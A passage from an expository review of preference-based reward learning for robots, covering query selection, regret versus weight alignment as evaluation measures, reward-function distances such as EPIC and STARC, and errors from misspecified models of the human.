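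The robot can also use the value of information to decide when to stop asking questions. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) suggests stopping when the value falls below a tolerance or below the cost of asking. However, the usual calculation accounts for only the next question, and *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that this approximation "can be led astray".

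For example, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the weights (0.6, 0.8) and 0.1 to (0, 1), and people answer "B or C" correctly 80% of the time. If the person says C, the probability of (0.6, 0.8) drops to 0.69, and B is still the best choice. Neither answer changes the robot's behaviour, so the question has a value of zero and the robot stops asking. But if the person answered C to two such questions, with independent errors, the probability would fall to 0.36 and the robot would switch to C. The two questions together are worth about 0.013. By stopping, the robot accepts a 10% chance of carrying out a trajectory with a regret of 0.3.

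### Labelling images on an exploration mission

*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) applies a similar calculation to robots that look for scientifically interesting sights in places like the deep sea. The robot takes far more pictures than it can transmit, so it only occasionally sends one to a human operator, who labels it as interesting or not. The robot uses these labels to plan its path.

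To choose which picture to ask about, the robot considers each unlabelled one in turn. It imagines that the operator calls the picture interesting, retrains its reward model with that label, and plans a new path. It then calculates how much more reward the retrained model predicts for the new path than for the current one. It does the same for the label "not interesting". The picture's score is the average of the two gains, weighted by the predicted probability of each label. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the operator finds a picture interesting. If that label would lead to a path with four additional interesting sights, and the other label would change nothing, the picture scores 1.2. A picture whose label is very uncertain still scores zero if the robot would follow the same path either way.

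Jamieson and colleagues ran 69,120 simulated missions on artificial maps and on a map of a real coral reef. At every transmission speed, the robot collected at least as much reward with the regret-based rule as with random selection, regular sampling or information gain, and up to 17% more than with the next-best rule. The advantage was small when the robot could send nearly every picture, or so few that it barely learned anything before the mission ended.

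The same robot ended up with a less accurate map of what the operator found interesting than the robot that maximised information gain. Jamieson and colleagues conclude that information gain suits learning before a mission and the regret-based rule suits learning during one. But the timing may matter less than whether the robot will use the reward model again. A robot learning for one known route has little use for an accurate map of distant terrain, whether it trains beforehand or on the way.

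### Information directed reward learning

A maximum-regret robot can only ask people to compare complete trajectories, each of which is best for some weights. Lindner and colleagues removed this restriction by separating the decision the robot needs to make from the question it asks.

In one example, a robot has four steps in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it hasn't learned. There is a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and only two routes could be best. Both routes collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to ask the person to rate the apple and the corn. Learning all the person's tastes would take four questions.

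The method first draws several reward functions from the belief, usually five, and finds the best behaviour for each. Among these, it picks the two behaviours whose difference in reward is the most uncertain. It then searches all the available questions for the one with the highest information gain about that difference. With linear rewards and a Gaussian belief, the uncertainty is the variance

Var(θ · Δf) = Δfᵀ Σ Δf, where Δf = f(ξ₁) − f(ξ₂)

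and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. Any feature that has the same value in both trajectories drops out, as the cherry and the pear do in the example. The robot asks the question whose answer would leave the smallest variance.

Lindner and colleagues rejected the objective of maximising information about which trajectory is best, partly because it would lead the robot to use questions on trajectories with nearly equal rewards, where choosing the wrong one would make little difference to the person.

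On Driver, the new method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. The gap was much larger in a task where a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, regret was 2.4 with the new method, 13.3 with information gain and 11.8 with random questions. The new method first asked for ratings of clips near the start of the corridor, then of clips further along as the robot learned to move. The other methods asked about the whole corridor from the outset. The new method's learned reward function was not necessarily more accurate than theirs.

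The improvement took about 40 hours of computation per run, compared with 2 to 3 for the simpler methods. Choosing the candidate behaviours only once, at the start, halved the time but raised regret to 7.6. In a larger test on eight standard movement tasks, the method learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few. It is designed to produce good behaviour in a single environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that it may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use elsewhere.

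### Letting the designer choose the measure

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that maximum-regret querying requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights. Their alternative lets a designer choose any measure m(θ, θ′) of how well two settings of the weights agree. The robot asks the question after which two random draws from its updated belief would agree the most, on average. This appears to require a new sample from the belief for every imagined answer, but the objective simplifies to

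score(q) = Σ E[ P(a | θ) × P(a | θ′) × m(θ, θ′) ] / P(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers and both draws come from the current belief. One sample is therefore enough to score all the questions. Information gain is a special case of this framework.

The framework also covers robot regret. If m is the negative of the loss L(θ, θ′), the robot minimises the robot regret it expects after the answer, for a person drawn from its belief. In the tray example, this expected regret falls from 0.27 before any question to 0.08 after "A or C", but only to 0.113 after "B or C". The two questions have the same value of information, because each lowers the expected regret of the deployed trajectory by 0.075. A robot built to lower robot regret may therefore ask different questions from one built to improve the trajectory it deploys.

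Ellis and colleagues tested the method with three measures other than regret: whether two reward functions predict the same answers, whether they rank trajectories similarly, and how far apart they are under a standard distance called EPIC. The designer can calculate these measures on trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions come from somewhere else. In one experiment, the simulated user answered questions about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the learned reward then had to work for a different model. Every version of the method beat information gain on every measure used in that experiment, and the same was true on synthetic data and on a task about the quality of online comments. These results are indirect evidence that lower regret is achievable.

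The 2026 comparison in which boundary lookahead beat information gain also favours concentrating on uncertainty that affects decisions.

### Scoring a strategy by its own objective

Using regret to compare robots may look unfair when one of them chooses its questions to reduce regret, because that robot would be expected to score well.

The analogy is only partly right, because the robot never has access to θ\*, the weights that the researcher uses to score it. It can only calculate losses between weights that it considers possible. Choosing questions to reduce regret also doesn't guarantee low regret. Maximum-regret querying fell behind in the last two questions on Driver, and Lindner and colleagues got disappointing results from it on regret, the measure it was built for. On the online comments, the version of Ellis and colleagues' method built to predict answers eventually beat the ranking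 version at ranking, although they had expected each version to do best on its own measure.

Wilde and colleagues argue that regret is the right score because people judge a robot by what it does rather than by the weights in its planner. Alignment isn't neutral either, since it measures how well the robot knows θ and so favours a strategy that maximises information about θ. Since every measure favours some strategy, it makes sense to choose the measure that reflects what the user wants, which is regret for a robot that will do one known task.

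This reply justifies regret as the main score only for the tasks and trajectories in the test. If the robot's questions compare the same few trajectories that the researcher uses to calculate regret, the robot may learn to rank those trajectories and little else. A second measure shows what the robot gave up. The extra reward in the exploration study was real, but the less accurate map would matter to an operator who planned to use it on the next mission.

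A second measure is most convincing when the competing strategy was designed to do well on it. Bıyık and colleagues promoted information gain partly because it produces easy questions, so the result of 0.94 against 0.84 on Driver is harder to attribute to a favourable choice of measure than the path error is. A researcher could also use a measure that neither strategy optimises, such as which final trajectory people choose when they don't know which robot learned it. The 2020 paper on maximum-regret querying included no such test and recommended a user study as future work.

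### Final regret and regret along the way

The best questions also depend on when the robot has to perform. Suppose a robot delivers lunch to one of four equally likely people. One wants the tray left outside the room. The other three want it inside, one on the desk, one by the bed and one at the window. A person loses 1 unit of reward if the tray is in the wrong place, but those who want it inside lose only 0.2 if it is in the middle of the room. Before asking any questions, the robot does best to choose the middle, with an expected regret of (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.40.

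The robot could first ask "inside or outside?" and then check whether the person wants the desk. Or it could first find out whether the person belongs to the pair "outside or desk" or the pair "bed or window", and then separate the two people in that pair. If everyone answers without error, the expected regret of the deployed trajectory is as follows:

| Questions answered | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
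| "Inside or outside?" first | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pairs first | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |

Starting with "inside or outside?" gives a lower sum of regret over the two answers, 0.25 against 0.35. Starting with the pairs gives a lower final regret, because two questions are enough to identify anyone. A robot that maximises the value of information one question ahead would start with "inside or outside?", because the first answer lowers regret by 0.25 instead of 0.05. That is the better choice if the person might stop after one answer, but if they will certainly answer two, it is better to start with the pairs.

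The conflict is sharper for a learner that can only find out about an option by trying it. Researchers study this case as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who wants a low total regret soon spends most turns on the machine that looks best, and so learns little about the others. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proved that the more tightly a strategy limits its total regret, the higher its final regret must be in the worst case. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relationship as

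final regret ≥ exp(−C × total regret)

for some positive constant C. If total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of turns, n, this limit shrinks no faster than a power of n. Trying every machine equally often makes final regret fall exponentially, at the price of a much larger total.

A robot that shows trajectories on a screen doesn't have this limit, because it can ask about a poor trajectory without carrying it out. Lindner and colleagues score only the behaviour the robot has learned by the end, so their method can choose questions purely for the information they provide. One bandit algorithm uses an equivalent measure of information but is designed to minimise total regret, so it must weigh the information from each action against the reward the action is expected to lose.

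## Whether low regret means the preferences were learned

A robot that carries the tray along the compromise trajectory, B, has zero regret for the person with weights (0.6, 0.8), but it may still be wrong about those weights. B is the best trajectory whenever the ratio of the smoothness weight to the speed weight is between 3/7 and 7/3, which covers 48% of the directions θ can take when neither weight is negative. This person's ratio is 4/3, but a robot that had learned a ratio of 1/2 or 2 would also choose B.

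Averaging over the belief doesn't remove the problem, because robot regret still reaches zero as soon as every θ left in the belief falls within that range, even if the belief is spread evenly across it.

Wilde and colleagues call a set of weights with the same best path an equivalence region. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that such regions occur even when a robot can move continuously, not only when it picks from a short list of trajectories. For example, many different weights will make a robot pass as close as it can to an obstacle in its way. The robot switches to the other side of the obstacle only when the weight on a short path is high enough.

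If the learned and true preferences share a best trajectory, the error does no harm until the task changes. Suppose the robot has learned (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), and a trolley now blocks B. The person wants C, which is worth 0.8 to them, but the robot chooses A, which is worth 0.6, so the person loses 0.2. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* describes the same pattern. If a person ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C and the robot has learned A, C, B, the robot will behave perfectly as long as it can reach A, but otherwise it will choose C, the person's least favourite.

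The question "A or C" would have exposed the mistake, though it looked like a waste of the person's time while B was available.

An error in the overall scale of θ never matters, but an error in the ratio between two weights can go unnoticed in one room and leave the person worse off in the next.

### Equal alignment and unequal regret

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give an example in which a vehicle drives to a goal at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and arcs. The planner can choose the radius of the arcs within limits. The two features, both of which count against a path, are its length and its jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes. The user weights them equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates of these weights are wrong by the same amount, one putting too much weight on jerk and the other too much on length.

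| Estimated weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | Regret, original goal | Regret, different goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Overweighting length causes more than six times as much regret as overweighting jerk when the robot drives to the original goal, but none when the goal is moved. A robot that learned the weights (0.6, 0.4) while driving to the second goal would finish with zero regret, then produce the worst result in the table when it drove to the original goal.

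Alignment can't distinguish the two estimates because it leaves out the planner. As the estimated weights move away from θ\*, the user's reward may stay level and then drop suddenly when the planner switches to a different path. Where those drops occur depends on the task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora plot this for five users and both goals, and the curves for the two goals look very different.

### How much regret a small error in the weights allows

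An error in the weights does put a limit on regret. Let Δf = f(ξ_θ\*) − f(ξ_θ) be the difference in features between the person's favourite trajectory and the one that is best for θ. Regret is then θ\* · Δf. Under θ, no trajectory scores higher than ξ_θ, so θ · Δf is zero or negative, and subtracting it can't make the total smaller:

regret = θ\* · Δf ≤ θ\* · Δf − θ · Δf = (θ\* − θ) · Δf ≤ ‖θ\* − θ‖ × ‖Δf‖

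The last step holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Regret is therefore at most the distance between the two sets of weights multiplied by the distance between the features of their best trajectories.

If both sets of weights have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × alignment), which is 0.2 at an alignment of 0.98. In the tray example, the two most different trajectories, A and C, are 1.41 apart, so a robot with that alignment can't have a regret above 0.2 × 1.41, or about 0.28.

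The same inequality explains why, in the earlier case, the robot with the higher alignment had the higher regret. With the weights (0.34, 0.94), the robot chooses C, and the inequality limits its regret to 0.22. The actual regret is 0.18. The weights (0.91, 0.42) are further from the true weights, but with them the robot chooses B, so the difference in features is zero and the regret is too.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless the alignment is exactly 1, the difference in reward between the best trajectory and the robot's trajectory is unbounded, however close to 1 the alignment is. By the inequality above, this can only happen if there is no limit on how far apart the features of two trajectories can be. For example, at an alignment of 0.98, a regret of 100 requires two trajectories whose features are at least 500 apart. The theorem therefore covers all the tasks that anyone could construct,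 including ones with enormous feature values, whereas regret is bounded in any single task with a fixed set of trajectories.

Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 limits how large regret can be at a given alignment. With four features, the features of two trajectories can be at most 2 apart, so an alignment of 0.98 guarantees only that regret is 0.4 or less in any such task. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.05 would require an alignment of about 0.9997. The features in the Dubins example have a larger scale. The estimate with a regret of 0.52 is only 0.14 away from the user's weights, so the features of its path must differ from those of the best path by at least 3.7.

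The inequality implies that a robot that knows θ\* almost exactly will have low regret in every task with bounded features, but the converse doesn't hold. Low regret in one task only rules out the weights that would have led to a bad trajectory there, and the remaining weights may be far from θ\*.

### Carrying what was learned into a new task

A second theorem by Wilde and Alonso-Mora covers this case. It uses relative reward, which is one minus relative regret. If a robot's relative reward in the training task is at least δ, there are still test tasks in which the best lower bound on its relative reward is zero, whatever the value of δ.

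This could happen if the training task never varies one of the features. Suppose every trajectory in the training room is equally smooth. A robot with the weights (1, 0), which give no value to smoothness, picks the fastest trajectory and has zero regret. In the test room it can choose between a rough trajectory with features (0.01, 0) and a smooth one with features (0, 1). It picks the rough one, which is worth 0.006 to the person, instead of the smooth one, which is worth 0.8. Its relative reward falls from 100% in the training room to less than 1% in the test room.

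A theorem about the worst case doesn't show how common bad cases are, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran experiments on three kinds of task: Driver, Dubins and Server. Dubins has three features and involves a vehicle that drives near people. Server has eight features and involves an arm that serves drinks. Its trajectories come from a real robot system.

The experiments involved no learning. In each of 40 repeats, the researchers drew 100 sets of weights between 0 and 1, used some of them to represent users, and treated all 100 as estimates that a robot might have reached. This gave 1,000 combinations of user and task, and the table shows correlations averaged over them. A Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and a rank correlation measures how well the order of the estimates is preserved.

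| | Dubins | Driver | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with relative reward, Pearson | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alignment with relative reward, rank | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training with test reward, Pearson | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Training with test reward, rank | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.45 means that a linear fit on alignment explains about a fifth of the variation in reward. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. On Driver, the correlation between alignment and reward was 0.96 for some users and tasks and as low as −0.39 for others. In some tasks, nearly every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 led to near-optimal behaviour, but for one Dubins user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalised reward.

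Training and test rewards were very strongly correlated on Server, with a median correlation of 0.91, though the lowest was −0.21. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlations on Dubins and Driver as weak, but for Driver that describes the Pearson correlation better than the rank correlation, which was 0.76. On Driver, an estimate that did better than another in training usually did better in the test too, though the size of the gap was hard to predict. Getting the order right is mostly what matters for comparing query strategies.

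An earlier experiment, by Wilde and colleagues in 2020, gave a far more encouraging result. They trained on one Driver scene and made five test scenes by changing where the other car starts. They drew 40 random users and generated 200 estimates of each user's weights. Path error in training had a roughly linear relationship with path error in the test scenes, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation between weight error and path error in the test scenes was only 0.28. On Extended Driver, the two correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

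The training–test correlation is 0.92 in one paper and 0.48 in the other, although both papers have the same first author and include the Driver task. One likely reason is that the 2020 paper reports a single correlation for all 40 users, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora calculated a correlation for each user and task and then averaged the results. Suppose one user's two estimates have training errors of 0 and 0.1 and test errors of 0.1 and 0, and another user's have training errors of 0.9 and 1.0 and test errors of 1.0 and 0.9. The correlation for each user is −1, because the estimate that did better in training did worse in the test. Pooling the four points gives a correlation of 0.98, because the first user is easy to satisfy in both training and test and the second isn't.

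The 2020 users could also have weights of either sign, whereas Wilde and Alonso-Mora used only positive weights. With three or four features, two random sets of positive weights have an average alignment of about 0.8. If all the estimates are roughly sensible, their quality varies less, which tends to lower a correlation.

The choice of tasks may matter as well. Moving the other car's starting position leaves most of the driving problem unchanged. Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated their tasks at random, and in two of the five Driver tasks they plot, almost every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users. Good and bad estimates get similar scores on such a task, so a robot's score there can't predict much about its score on other tasks.

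Neither paper separates these explanations. The pooled correlation is relevant to whether a robot with a low error for some unknown user will also have a low error in a new scene. The correlation within each user, which was lower, is more relevant to deciding which of two strategies worked better for the same user. Training reward still predicted test reward about as well as alignment did on Dubins, and better on Driver by rank correlation and on Server by either correlation. The later results weaken the 2020 paper's case for regret over alignment but don't reverse it.

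On Mobile, the task of crossing a building, Wilde and colleagues found no correlation between training and test results for either measure, because a route between two points can only teach the robot about the areas near it. Maximum-regret querying beat information gain most clearly on this task, but success with one pair of points did not predict success with another.

Regret can mislead even when the task stays the same, if the robot learns its policy by trial and error instead of using a planner. In such systems, researchers often train the policy alongside the reward function and then judge the reward function by how that policy behaves. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that some reward functions look good on this test but fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly they fail can depend on the reward model's design and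 the trajectories in its training data. The paper recommends training a new policy from scratch as part of the evaluation.

### What other measures capture and miss

Suppose one tray robot overweights speed, with weights (0.8, 0.6), and another overweights smoothness, with weights (0.34, 0.94). The person ranks the trajectories B, C, A. Each robot reverses one pair in that ranking.

| Learned weights | Alignment | Pairs ranked correctly | Regret with B available | Regret with B blocked |
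|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| (0.34, 0.94) | 0.96 | 2 of 3 | 0.18 | 0 |

In either room, regret makes one of these robots look perfect. Alignment and the ranking show that both robots still have something to learn, but they don't show which mistake will be worse for the person.

**Alignment** is the same in every task, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a task. However, it depends on the units of the features. Measuring smoothness from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 divides its weight by 100. The person's weights become (0.6, 0.008) and the speed-leaning robot's become (0.8, 0.006), and the alignment between them rises from 0.96 to more than 0.9999. The preferences themselves haven't changed, and the robot still makes the same mistake when B is blocked.

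**Held-out prediction** tests whether the robot can predict a person's answers to questions it didn't learn from. A researcher can count the correct predictions or use the log-likelihood, which also accounts for the robot's confidence. Wilde and colleagues used the log-likelihood in 2021 alongside alignment and relative reward. Its great advantage over both is that it doesn't require θ\*, but a value such as −0.4 has no direct meaning for the person, so Wilde and colleagues consider it more suitable for comparing methods.

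The result also depends on the held-out questions. If they compare mediocre trajectories, a robot can predict most answers and still carry out the wrong trajectory, as happened with the randomly chosen comparisons in Hirota and colleagues' experiments. *STARC* argues more generally that a test set can only show that a reward function is accurate on data like the test set, and that a robot optimising the reward function will move away from those data.

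Language models provide the most detailed evidence on how well prediction accuracy tracks regret. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true one and the other nine as attempts to learn it. To estimate regret, they optimised a language model for the learned reward and measured how much of the available improvement in true reward it achieved.

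The Pearson correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 when the language model generated several responses and kept the one with the highest learned reward. It was 0.64 when PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, changed the language model itself. Both correlations are much stronger than those for alignment on robots, but models with similar accuracy still had quite different regrets.

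The choice of test prompts and responses made a clear difference. When the language model picked the best of several responses, accuracy on coding prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the result on coding prompts, but only 0.24 with the result on maths prompts. The most useful test pairs for this method combined a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO, which optimises harder, combined a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues also found that testing more responses per prompt improved the correlation, even with the same total number of samples.

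A robot's planner searches for the highest-scoring trajectory, so the PPO result is probably the closer parallel. If that result also holds for robots, the held-out set should include many trajectories that the person would consider good.

**EPIC distance**, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compares two reward functions without running a planner. It looks at the reward for single steps, where a step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. First it removes shaping, which means bonuses that depend only on how the robot moves between states and don't affect which behaviour is best. Then it calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution:

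EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. The coverage distribution can include steps that are impossible in the training environment, so EPIC can detect errors that regret in that environment would miss. It would distinguish the order A, B, C from A, C, B even while the robot could still reach A.

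A small EPIC distance also limits regret in environments that the robot hasn't seen, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps the robot will take there. If π_A is the best policy for the reward function R_A, and π_B is the best for R_B, then the regret of using π_B when R_A is the true reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and K is larger when the coverage distribution gives little probability to the steps that the two policies take. The guarantee can be very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 40,000. If γ is 0.95 and the EPIC distance is 0.1, the formula allows a regret of more than a million times the size of the reward function, far more than the robot could lose. Even so, the paper reports that in practice the distance predicted how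 well policies trained on a learned reward would do.

A large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret. If the next state is random regardless of what the robot does, every policy earns the same reward, so regret is zero for any pair of reward functions. The paper concludes that no distance between reward functions can set a minimum for regret in all environments.

EPIC also requires a true reward function to compare with. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that people use reward learning when they can't write that function down. It instead examines what the learned function responds to, by changing its inputs and mapping which parts of them matter, and finds that some learned functions work in surprising ways. If the learned function has only a few linear weights, a designer can read them and check whether any has an implausible sign.

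Later distances account for what can happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, 2022) introduced DARD, which uses an approximate model of the environment and compares rewards only on steps close to the training data. The paper reports that DARD predicted policy performance significantly better than earlier methods. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* argues that EPIC and DARD are ad hoc and behave badly in some settings.

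*STARC* proposes a family of distances between reward functions that give upper and lower bounds on regret. Its definition of regret is broader than the one for a deployed trajectory because it covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. Worst-case regret is the most true reward a person could lose by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward function rates at least as highly, as a share of the range of possible rewards. The speed-leaning tray robot would have regret under this definition even with B available, because it rates A above C and switching from C to A lowers the person's true reward by 0.2. A STARC distance is zero only if the learned and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

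This doesn't contradict the EPIC paper's claim about minimum regret, because a STARC distance depends on the environment. If the robot's actions make no difference, all policies do equally well under any given reward function, so both the regret and the distance are zero. But a researcher who wants to know how the robot will do in a new environment has to recalculate the distance for that environment.

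The STARC paper compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between the distance assigned to each pair and the regret of the best policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norms. On a simulated arm with continuous movements, the STARC distance put four reward functions in the expected order, but the values were far off: about 0.9 for two functions whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 for two opposite ones, probably because sampling noise only adds to the estimate. A researcher could use the distance on that arm to rank strategies but not to decide whether a robot had learned enough.

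**The trajectory alignment metric** in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories agree with those that a reward function implies. Because it compares preferences instead of weights, it can reveal a mistake that doesn't affect the best trajectory, like the order of A and C above. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether a disagreement is about a pair that the person hardly distinguishes or one where the wrong choice would be a disaster.

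### Scoring regret over several tasks

If the robot will only do one task, low regret on that task is enough. If it will have to work in other rooms or with other objects, the evaluation should include some of them.

The calculation changes very little. After each question, the researcher takes the current θ, finds its best trajectory in each test task, and scores those trajectories with θ\*. For T tasks,

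average test regret = (1/T) Σₜ [ R(best trajectory for θ\* in task t, θ\*) − R(best trajectory for θ in task t, θ\*) ]

Over the two rooms in the tray example, the speed-leaning robot's regret averages 0.10 and the smoothness-leaning robot's averages 0.09. In either room alone, one of them would have looked perfect and the other clearly worse. Basu and colleagues averaged regret over several test environments as early as 2018, so the practice is established, though it multiplies the number of planner calls by T.

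The robot shouldn't ask questions during the test tasks, or the researcher will again be measuring how well it learned those particular trajectories. Every feature should also matter in at least one test task. Mobile routes that all cross the same few areas, for example, wouldn't test the weights for the rest of the building.

Easy tasks lower the average regret and can hide a poor result on a harder one. If a robot has a regret of 0.2 on one task and near zero on nine others where almost any weights would do, its average is about 0.02. The highest regret over all tasks should therefore appear next to the average.

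Random test tasks can miss rare failures. If the robot would do badly in 5% of the tasks it might face, ten random tasks have a 60% chance of including none of them. It takes 59 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora therefore suggest choosing test tasks actively or adversarially. This could give a limit on the error in any test task and so soften their second theorem.

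They also suggest a way to choose among the different weights that low regret allows. From all the weights that earn as much reward in training as its current estimate, the robot would pick the ones that do best in the worst test case, without asking the person anything more. They propose this as future work and don't test it.

Finding an adversarial task in simulation is straightforward in principle because the researcher knows θ\*. For a given θ, the regret in a task is θ\* · Δf, so the researcher varies the task, for instance by moving the goal, the obstacles or the other cars, and keeps the version with the most regret. The inequality above implies that the worst tasks are those in which the best trajectories for θ and θ\* differ greatly in the features whose weights the robot has wrong. For the speed-leaning tray robot, this would mean a room where the only options are a very fast trajectory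 and a very smooth one.

The researcher should run the same search over the same set of tasks for every strategy, and should restrict that set to tasks the robot could plausibly meet. If there were no limit on the features, the search could find a task with arbitrarily high regret for any robot whose alignment is below 1.

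## When the robot's model of the person is wrong

In most of the simulations described so far, the simulated user has the features and the pattern of mistakes that the robot assumes, so the robot only has to learn θ\*. The simulated users in *Asking Smarter Questions* work this way.

More flexible simulations can be circular in the same way. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* gives its 30 simulated users curved reward functions instead of fixed weights, but draws them from the same general family of smooth functions that the robot assumes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard choice model assumes one particular noise structure, and also describes a way to learn from error-free answers.

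If the shared model is right and the questions are varied enough, the belief concentrates on θ\*, and the regret curve shows how quickly. If the model is wrong, the belief usually still concentrates, but on the weights

θ† = the θ that minimises the average of KL(person's answer probabilities ‖ model's answer probabilities under θ)

If the robot's model of how a person answers questions is wrong, its estimate tends to settle on θ†, the weights that minimize the average KL divergence between the person's actual answer probabilities and the model's predictions. KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Regret then levels off at whatever the person loses when the robot acts on θ† instead of their true weights. Because the average covers only the questions the robot asked, two query strategies can settle on different weights even with unlimited answers.

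### A feature the robot lacks

Suppose the person in the tray example, with weights (0.6, 0.8) on speed and smoothness, also has a weight of −0.4 on noise, which the robot can't measure. Trajectories A, B and C cross a bare floor, where the tray rattles. A fourth trajectory, D, crosses a rug.

| Trajectory | Speed, smoothness | Noise | Reward from the robot's features | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
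| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The person likes D best, but the robot will never choose it because for every θ at least one of the other trajectories scores higher. The robot starts with the belief of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and asks "A or C" and then "B or C". These three trajectories are equally noisy, so noise doesn't affect the person's answers, which are C and then B, as before.

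| Questions answered | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot regret with the robot's features | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Robot regret with the full reward | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

A researcher whose simulated user cares only about speed and smoothness would plot the top row and conclude that the robot had finished learning. The real person would keep losing 0.26 no matter how many questions the robot asked.

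The robot could find evidence that its model is wrong by asking "B or D". The person picks D, although B is better on both features the robot measures. If neither weight is negative, the standard model gives that answer a probability of at most 47.5%, so ten such independent answers in a row would have a probability of at most about 0.06%. But Bayes' rule rescales the belief after each answer, which discards the evidence that every θ predicted the answers badly. A designer can keep that evidence by recording the probability of each answer before the rescaling.

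*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses similar evidence. When a person's demonstrations depend on distance to people, but the robot has no feature for that distance, all values of θ explain the demonstrations about equally badly, so the robot lowers its confidence in its model. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) had a robot learn less from corrections that its features couldn't explain. This significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and preserved performance on relevant ones.

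This check can fail if a known feature is correlated with the missing one. In the 2020 paper, distance from a laptop could stand in for distance from a person, and the robot became more certain as it received more demonstrations that fitted the wrong explanation. The same can happen with the tray. Suppose D isn't available and the rug lies under A and C, so that only B is noisy. The full rewards are now 0.60 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.80 for C, so the person prefers C. The robot concludes that the person cares only about smoothness, and it deploys C. Full regret is zero because C is the person's real favourite, though a researcher who left out noise and scored the robot with (0.6, 0.8) would report 0.18. If someone then moves the rug under B, the robot still chooses C, and the person gets 0.40 instead of 0.98.

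A robot can also have the right feature but measure it wrongly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers robots that must estimate part of the situation. People judge what really happened, but the robot calculates features from its estimates. This mismatch adds an error to the learned reward that asking more questions doesn't reduce, unlike the usual error from having a limited number of answers.

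One remedy is for the robot to learn the reward from its raw state instead of a designer's list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this with 15 simulated people who taught an arm to carry coffee, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The final trajectory's regret was about the same as for a robot that knew all the relevant features. The tray robot could learn this way to avoid part of the floor, but without a microphone it couldn't learn that noise was the reason.

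### The wrong rate or pattern of mistakes

Suppose two settings of the weights are possible, each with its own best trajectory, and the person loses 1 unit of reward if the robot chooses the wrong one. When asked a question that distinguishes the two settings, the person answers correctly 70% of the time. One robot's model of the person uses this rate, and another's uses 95%.

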